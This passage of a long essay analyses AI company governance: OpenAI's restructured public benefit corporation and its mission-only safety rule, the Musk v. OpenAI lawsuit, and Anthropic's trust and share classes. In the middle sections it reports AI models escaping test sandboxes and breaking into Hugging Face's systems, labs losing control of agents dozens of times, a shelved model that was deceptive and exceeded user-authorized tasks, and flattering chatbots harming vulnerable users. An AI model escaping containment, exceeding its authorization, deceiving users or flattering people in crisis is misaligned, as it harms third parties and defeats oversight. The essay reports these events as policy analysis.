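- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

OpenAI also agreed to publish its Charter, a statement of principles. In it, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

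The Foundation's control over the board is incomplete, because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult while the Foundation owns 26 percent of the stock, because if it opposed a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the rest would have to vote for it.

The agreements make it much harder for OpenAI to drop its mission than for a typical PBC, which normally needs only a board resolution and a bare majority of the voting stock. But the state cannot veto a change. Bonta gets three weeks' notice, during which he can decide whether to go to court. The Foundation may also choose to give up its special stock, and it would then lose its power to appoint directors.

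Not For Private Gain argues that the restructuring narrowed the states' legal authority because the nonprofit no longer manages the business. Officials could still supervise OpenAI more closely in practice, since they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

### Safety decisions without the shareholders

Under the PBC's charter, directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On other matters, such as what to charge for ChatGPT, they balance the usual three interests.

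Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes helps users break into computer networks, and that fixing the problem would delay the release by six months and cost $2 billion in sales. The board of an ordinary PBC could weigh the danger against the lost sales and release the model. OpenAI's board may consider only whether releasing it would help AGI benefit humanity.

A director could still argue that the $2 billion would serve the mission by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The rule bars directors from considering shareholders' interest in the revenue, but it is unclear whether it also bars this argument. Just as directors of an ordinary corporation may protect users as a means to profit, OpenAI's directors can perhaps still pursue profit as a means to their mission. That makes the rule weaker than it sounds, but a director must still explain what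 the money would buy and why humanity would gain from it, and cannot rely on investors' expectations of growth.

When directors of an ordinary PBC make a decision, they must weigh the interests of the people it harms as a separate consideration. Because of the ban on considering "any other interest", OpenAI's directors can count those people only as part of humanity when they decide safety issues. A director could therefore conclude that a model that badly hurts a few thousand people still serves the mission.

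It is also unclear whether the rule is consistent with the PBC statute, which tells directors to balance shareholders' interests against other interests and makes no exception for safety. An investor who lost money could argue that a charter cannot cancel a duty the statute imposes. The memorandum relies on Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, which lets a charter depart from the usual rule that the board manages the company. OpenAI could also argue that investors could read the charter before they bought shares. Jennings made the rule a condition of not objecting, but her view does not bind a court.

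### Who could enforce it

Suppose OpenAI's directors released the hacking model because investors wanted growth before a stock market listing, and the minutes recorded that reason. At another PBC, the safe harbor would probably protect the directors. But the safe harbor covers decisions that call for balancing, and Section 367's ownership threshold covers suits over the balancing duty. Whether either applies to OpenAI's directors depends on whether breaking the mission-only rule counts as a failure to balance.

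OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a suit to enforce the charter's rule is a suit to enforce the balancing duty, because the rule only governs how directors strike the balance on one kind of issue. In that case the safe harbor would apply, and a shareholder would need about $17 billion of stock to sue. A plaintiff could answer that the rule forbids directors to balance, so her suit enforces the charter and not the balancing duty. If she is right, she might be able to sue with a single share, and the safe harbor would not help the directors. Section 365(c) might not help them either, since it covers failures to balance, and a director who knowingly ignored the charter could be acting in bad faith.

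The plaintiff seems to have the better argument. If OpenAI's lawyers were right, directors could openly break the rule and the law would still treat them as having done their duty. But she might lose, and she would have the usual trouble with damages. A court order would help her more than it would in a normal balancing case, since a judge could tell the board to decide again without considering the revenue. Evidence is the bigger problem, because few directors will write down a reason that their charter forbids.

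Few shareholders would want to bring this case, because it would enforce a rule that goes against their own financial interests. The Foundation is in a much better position to enforce the rule. It can replace the directors without going to court, and the memorandum requires a contract that gives its safety committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions.

The attorneys general own no stock in OpenAI and don't need it to enforce their agreements. Bonta can take disputes under the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. But the agreement is between Bonta and the nonprofit, and the relevant term, read literally, requires only that the PBC's charter contain the mission-only rule, which it does. If a PBC director then breaks the rule, OpenAI could argue that this breaches the charter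 but not the memorandum.

The states have a stronger argument under charity law, because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. *Not For Private Gain* argues that an attorney general can therefore intervene if the Foundation's directors fail to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the safety committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Members of the public have no similar right under the memorandum, which applies only to its parties.

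### Is flattery a safety issue?

All of this applies only to "safety and security" issues, a phrase with no public definition. Under the agreements, it includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does in that role, so the committee can bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. But OpenAI has not published the September 2024 written consent of the nonprofit's board that sets out the committee's authority, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee its right of approval. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI could easily clear this up by disclosing the contract's wording.

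Suppose OpenAI were the company with the flattering chatbot. If the flattery is a safety issue, the directors must ignore what the $300 million a year is worth to shareholders. They would have to approve the correction unless they honestly thought the mission was better served without it. If the flattery is a product issue, they balance shareholders' interests with other interests, as any PBC board does, and the safe harbor protects them even if they keep the flattery.

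There is a good case that at least part of the problem is a safety issue. The memorandum requires OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from its AI. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that, a month before signing it, Bonta said he had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, and about other harms from children's use of chatbots. Bonta presumably considers such harms a safety matter. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

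However, the company's main safety framework concentrates on very large dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that excessive praise is a matter of tone, which product managers routinely adjust. The strongest cases for treating it as a safety issue are probably conversations with people in crisis. Praising a bad business plan also does harm, but fewer people would call that unsafe.

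Whoever decides whether a problem counts as a safety issue may therefore decide the outcome, and the PBC has a reason to define safety narrowly. If that classification were challenged in court, the judge would probably interpret the charter without deferring to the board. To avoid that dispute, the PBC could send doubtful cases to the committee.

At least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, and that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. Because the states are suing over the harm itself, they don't need to show that flattery is a safety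 issue under OpenAI's charter.

### Two delays and a shelved model

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

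The delays Kolter described are encouraging, because a committee that can hold up a release just by asking for more data has real influence, and a company that resented the committee would have found a way to object. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The delays may even have come before the restructuring, since the committee is older than the agreements.

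In August 2026, OpenAI also paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It had determined that its forthcoming Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

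Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a much larger safety correction than the GPT-4o rollback, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of a leading model. Still, the decision is hard to attribute to the mission-only rule. Jain's explanation leaves open whether the committee ordered it or managers made it themselves. An ordinary corporation could easily have done the same for business reasons, since customers won't pay for long for an AI agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

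These episodes count against the strongest version of Lévesque's view, that AI companies always choose money over mission when the two conflict. OpenAI has accepted delays that presumably cost it money. But a delay of a month or two is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up $300 million every year, and there is no public example of the committee demanding a sacrifice on that scale.

Not For Private Gain is more critical of OpenAI's written policies. The company uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. The current version dates from April 2025, though the framework promises a review at least once a year. The framework still does not mention the committee's power to halt a release, or that the nonprofit and the PBC are now separate entities. In August OpenAI said it would update the framework in light of the July breach and Astra's abilities. The coalition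 argues that safeguards should have been in place before the company needed them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. California can fine a developer that fails to follow its own SB 53 framework up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new framework deals largely with models that it releases. The new framework also lacks the Preparedness Framework's requirement that OpenAI stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in certain areas.

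OpenAI still has both documents, so it has not formally abandoned the stricter promises. But it has limited the promises that carry a fine.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

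The incident showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, cannot prevent damage that a model does before release. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have demanded stronger isolation or better monitoring of the tests. It is not public whether the committee knew such measures were needed. On June 27 OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company resumed its hacking tests on July 7, three days after agents crashed one of its servers. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

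The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That judgment is probably premature. The rule binds the PBC's directors and the members of the safety committee, but staff let the tests continue, and there is no public evidence that any director weighed shareholders' financial interests against the danger. The staff may have honestly misjudged how serious the problem was. Still, the rule has a weakness, because staff make most safety decisions, and an engineer under pressure to finish a test on schedule has no legal duty to ignore shareholders' financial interests.

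OpenAI said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the breach. The company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. His claim has some support, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious of the three.

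Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. Fifteen states had also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

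The suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. Bonta could have brought similar claims against a company that had made him no promises. These claims have practical advantages over one alleging a breach of the mission-only rule, because he does not have to prove what any director was thinking or define "safety and security", and he can sue the PBC directly.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the judge counted misled customers instead. The defendants are the PBC and the Foundation, so part of any penalty could come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting.

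The complaint also suggests that the right to regular meetings has been less useful than it looked. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". Bonta now alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, he had to sue to find out what had happened, despite a year of scheduled meetings. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. The court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

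### Who sits on the two boards

Until September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to both boards in July, ahead of a possible 2027 listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

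On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second separate director several weeks before the deadline. In *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard marking the agreements' first anniversary, critics called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected it was a publicity move after the July breach.

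Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants good publicity, though the timing may well have been convenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by results they can verify from outside.

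Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board as well. On safety issues, the law requires them to consider only the mission in both roles, so the overlap should matter less there than elsewhere. It matters more when someone has to decide whether an issue concerns safety, because the PBC's directors can consider money if it does not. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors, because if the PBC's board ignored the mission, nine of the eleven people responsible for replacing it would be judging their own conduct.

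The Foundation's wealth may also affect its judgment. Most of it is OpenAI stock, and the warrant pays only if the shares rise at least tenfold in 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. A higher share price would also give the Foundation more money for charity, so its directors could sincerely see it as good for humanity.

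Staffing is a simpler problem. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any full-time staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

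Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and it makes sense for the PBC to do the research. But a handful of part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees without help. The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the final say if the Foundation and the PBC disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs. If the committee has no staff of its own, that may be because nine directors who also run the PBC have not insisted on it.

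### The first annual report

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission. None had appeared when the Not For Private Gain coalition completed its review in September, but the coalition expected one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The memorandum gives no date, only "at least annually", so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

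The reporting requirement is stricter than the PBC statute's because the report must be annual and public, but OpenAI still decides what to include. Not For Private Gain has asked for specific information, including how OpenAI defines "safety and security", when the committee has delayed a model and what staff it has. OpenAI could provide most of this information in a few pages without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

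The coalition also wants to know whether the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Another coalition, whose letter the Economic Security Project publicized, asked Bonta to assess before the listing whether the Foundation is independent enough and has received its fair share of the company. Bonta has the most leverage before the shares start trading, because new investors will pay a price that reflects the rules in place at the time and will have a reason to fight any attempt to tighten them.

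## Musk v. OpenAI and the limits on outsiders

The attorneys general can go to court over OpenAI's charitable purpose because that is part of their job, but hardly anyone else can. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in federal court in California in August 2024, alleging that it had abandoned that purpose. He lost on May 18, 2026, because a jury found that he had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

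### Donor, co-founder and competitor

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in a January 2026 ruling that he had given it about $38 million by 2020, a third of it for office rent (reprinted in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for AGI and discussed setting up a business. Musk told the others he would stop paying unless they committed to the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" funding their startup for free.

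Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman also reassured Musk, but in November he wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI launched its commercial subsidiary a year later and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk argued that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that made them rich.

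Musk began with 26 claims and went to trial on two, after dropping his fraud claims two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. One of the two remaining claims was breach of charitable trust, which means misusing property that the holder must legally use for charity. The other was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit.

Musk's right to sue depended on his donations. Helping to found OpenAI gave him inside knowledge and many old emails, but former directors have no special right to enforce a charity's mission.

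Musk is also a competitor through xAI, and he once bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI. TIME (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the court it was too late "to gin up something to harm a competitor". Musk could still have been right that OpenAI broke a promise, but he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring, which would have helped xAI whatever his motives were.

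### What the judge let him argue

Musk brought three of the original claims derivatively, on the nonprofit's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them for lack of standing but let him continue as a donor. In March 2025 she ruled on his request for an early injunction to stop OpenAI's planned conversion.

The judge denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. The case depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and she called that question a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk had no gift agreement that set out conditions. There was also evidence that he had once considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself.

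But the judge also wrote in the ruling that if a trust existed, the balance of hardships would favor Musk. Local News Matters quotes her saying that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when public money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial on that claim.

The judge found Musk's standing sufficient for that motion but doubted whether there was a trust for him to enforce. Some commentators misread the order. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, for example, described his standing as uncertain.

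OpenAI then asked her to reject his remaining claims without a trial. It argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had given up his interest in the money by donating through intermediaries. She rejected both arguments in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that the terms of his gifts required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and be open source.

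In January 2026, Musk sought more than $100 billion for himself. Three weeks before the trial, he asked that the money go to the nonprofit instead. OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit is derivative, and that the judge had already ruled Musk could not bring derivative claims.

Any donor could face the same problem. If he asks for the money for himself, he seems to be taking it from a charity, but if he asks for it on the charity's behalf, he may lose his right to sue. The judge was still hearing arguments about remedies when the jury returned its verdict, according to Michigan Public (2026).

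Musk also wanted an order holding OpenAI to its original commitments, with "[a]ny future product release" subject to the court's continuing authority. This part of his case came closest to a way to correct safety decisions, since a judge could in theory have held back a dangerous model. OpenAI called the idea unworkable because the court would have to police business decisions indefinitely. The objection was clearly in OpenAI's interest, but it was probably right. A judge has no staff to test models, and the rest of Musk's case was about OpenAI's corporate form and who profited from it, which gave a court little basis for deciding when a model is safe to release.

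### What the jury decided

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both claims. Timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors did not answer the later ones, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Free Press Journal reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before roughly August 2021. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023.

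The jurors did not have to explain their answer, but there was plenty of evidence that Musk knew earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the commercial subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." But the judge had noted in January that nothing suggested Altman told Musk how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred to the business.

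The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust also failed. The jurors did not need to consider OpenAI's defense, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

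Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled. Two of his companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate case that goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026). The companies allege that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolize the chatbot market, and the case does not concern OpenAI's mission.

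Musk lost on the time limit, so the ruling mostly concerns what he knew and when. If the judge had instead held that donors have no standing, other donors would have had reason to give up. If the jury had decided the merits for OpenAI, the company could say that it had kept its promises to Musk, or had never made any that the law would enforce. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* makes the same point, and adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

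Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company drifts from its mission. OpenAI changed over about eight years, through a subsidiary, several deals with Microsoft and a restructuring. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to show much harm, but by the last step the time limit may have been running for years. Musk was unusually well informed, though, so a donor who learned less from OpenAI might have more time to sue.

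### Why the attorney general comes first

For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, because a charity that anyone could sue would spend its money on legal fees. For a similar reason, the public can't sue under the PBC statute.

The California Supreme Court relaxed the rule in *Holt* (1964). It still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but it saw little danger in letting a charity's own trustees sue, since they are few and are responsible for running it. It also recognized that an attorney general cannot watch every charity alone.

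The exceptions are narrow. A director can sue, as can someone the attorney general authorizes (a "relator") and some donors. In a 2005 case that Gonzalez Rogers relied on, a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that it support basic research. If the university broke the conditions, the gift would pass to another medical school. The donor said the university had appointed someone unqualified, and the court let the case go ahead.

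Most donors are in a weaker position than that donor, because they give money without writing down conditions. Musk had emails, but OpenAI's lawyers said his money came with "no strings attached". In any case, donors can't seek some remedies. OpenAI pointed out that under California law, only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director.

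These exceptions do little for the people most likely to notice a dangerous model, such as OpenAI engineers and ChatGPT users, because they are neither donors nor directors. They could ask to become relators, but that requires the attorney general's permission, so it helps little if the attorney general does not want to act against the company.

The rule therefore depends heavily on one official in each state. An attorney general's charity lawyers supervise many organizations, and few of those lawyers are likely to know how to judge whether a model is ready for release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected, which might make them reluctant to confront a large employer or eager to pursue an unpopular company for publicity. A member of the public who disagrees with an attorney general's decision generally can't get a court to reverse it.

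Secrecy makes this worse. The two offices spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and published the terms they obtained. But the public read Brockman's private notes because Musk sued, and the safety committee's chair testified at the trial about how the committee had delayed models. This is a good argument for letting at least a few outsiders sue, even those with mixed motives. *Holt* supports it, since the court found no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power".

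### The 2025 petitions

Other critics of OpenAI, including some former employees, petitioned Bonta and Jennings to block the plan to end the nonprofit's control, which was cheaper than suing. Some worried that OpenAI, no longer accountable to its mission, might build AI that outperforms humans (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

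A petitioner doesn't need standing, a gift agreement or a theory of damages. The attorneys general already had the legal authority, and the petitioners only had to persuade them to use it.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. A restructuring still went ahead in October, on the two states' conditions, so the petitioners did not get everything they wanted.

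It is hard to know how much of this the petitions caused. Bonta's office was already reviewing the plan, and Musk was also putting pressure on OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had warned about irreparable harm two months before the announcement, and only days before it she had let some of his claims proceed toward trial. Musk's lawsuit may therefore have helped preserve the nonprofit's control even though he lost. Still, OpenAI made its concessions to the attorneys general, and no court ordered it to change its structure.

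Members of the public cannot enforce the October agreements, so the petitioners have influence only as long as the attorneys general are willing to listen. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Harvard law professor Jesse Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreements, should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. If Bonta and Jennings agreed, the petitioners could complain, but they would have no vote and probably no legal case.

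### When there is no charity

Musk and the petitioners both relied on the fact that OpenAI began as a charity. Most PBCs did not begin that way, and their money comes from investors and customers. There is therefore normally no charitable trust for a donor to enforce and no charity for an attorney general to supervise.

Musk's $38 million in gifts was enough for Gonzalez Rogers to let him sue over OpenAI's purpose. If he had instead invested $38 million in a private PBC worth $840 billion, he would have needed about 440 times as much stock to sue over the balancing duty. If he had sold his shares before the company changed course, he could not have sued over that duty at all.

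Section 284 of the Delaware Code allows the state's attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation, including a PBC, that has abused or misused its powers. A lawyer could argue that a company abuses its charter if it becomes a PBC and then ignores its public benefit.

That argument would face serious difficulties. The PBC statute protects directors who balance badly, so a judge would be reluctant to call a poor balance an abuse. Revocation is also far too drastic for most disputes about a model. It would threaten thousands of employees' jobs and a service used by millions of customers, when the aim was only to make the product safer. A company would therefore have good reason to doubt that the state would go through with it.

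An attorney general can also enforce laws that apply to every business, as Bonta is doing in his suit over the Hugging Face breach. If the company with the flattering chatbot advertised it as safe for people in a mental health crisis, a state could sue and might well force a correction. But if the company had been honest with users about the flattery and no law forbade it, the attorney general could not sue just because the directors had put $300 million a year ahead of the mission in their charter.

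## Anthropic's trust, charter and stock market listing

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. Its founders instead set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a mission guardian, a body given power over a company to protect its stated purpose. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. It has room for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

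For three years outsiders knew little about the trust's rules. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described them as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and a proposed charter as part of its application to list on Nasdaq. These documents give the trustees a lot of power over who sits on the board but much less over what the company does.

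### The trustees and the board

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the trustees would choose some of the directors at first and eventually a majority. They can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

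The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Four of the five seats were filled shortly before the listing, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

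The trust's right to elect a majority of the board is worth less if the trustees don't use it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) pointed out in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a safety correction that summer.

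### Five classes of stock

Anthropic separates voting rights from financial ownership by issuing five classes of stock. Class A, the ordinary stock that the public can buy, has one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28 percent of the company, hold Class N.

The other three classes of stock carry votes but no claim on profits. The trust's power to elect directors comes from a single Class T share. The seven founders control a single Class F share through a company they own jointly. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, however much new stock Anthropic issues. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

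| Who | Elect and remove directors | Amend the charter | Override or enforce the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Four of seven, with an additional approval for one seat | No general vote, but its directors can decline to propose a change | Trustees can enforce the trust agreement |
| The founders (Class F) | In effect, the other three | 50.1 percent of the general vote | Can enforce the agreement, and can overrule the trust together with employees |
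| Employees (Class E) | No vote in general elections | Vote only on certain limited matters | Can overrule the trust together with the founders |
| Ordinary shareholders (Class A) | Outvoted on the other three | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Can enforce the agreement with 10 percent of a defined class of votes, held for a year |
| Business partners (Class N) | None | None, unless the law requires a vote | No votes to count toward the 10 percent |

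The founders alone could defeat a resolution telling Anthropic to put profit first, by 50.1 percent of the vote to 49.9, even if every public shareholder voted for it.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, it is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore leave the decision largely to outside investors, though only on general matters and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The Class F share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

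Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors elected by ordinary shareholders. The trust's share has no expiration date, so the trustees would become the most powerful voters in the company.

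Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg's votes similarly protect him from Meta's other shareholders. Anthropic is unusual in that its founders elect only a minority of the directors.

This division also makes Anthropic's public benefit harder to delete from its charter than a typical PBC's. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose a charter change before shareholders vote on it. The directors elected by the trust could therefore block a deletion by refusing to propose it, even if the founders wanted it, and the founders could block one by voting their 50.1 percent against it. Investors angry about a safety correction could not simply elect a new board to delete the public benefit,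 as they could at an ordinary PBC.

### Overruling the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew how large the supermajority had to be, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

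The objection was a good one, because trustees who expected shareholders to abolish the trust after its first expensive decision would have a strong reason never to make one. The charter in force in early October did not settle whether shareholders had that power. As loops read it, converting the trust's share into common stock required the trust's own consent, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

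Under the structure Anthropic disclosed later that month, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). This fits other descriptions of the employees' stock. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says the stock gives employees a vote on specified protections.

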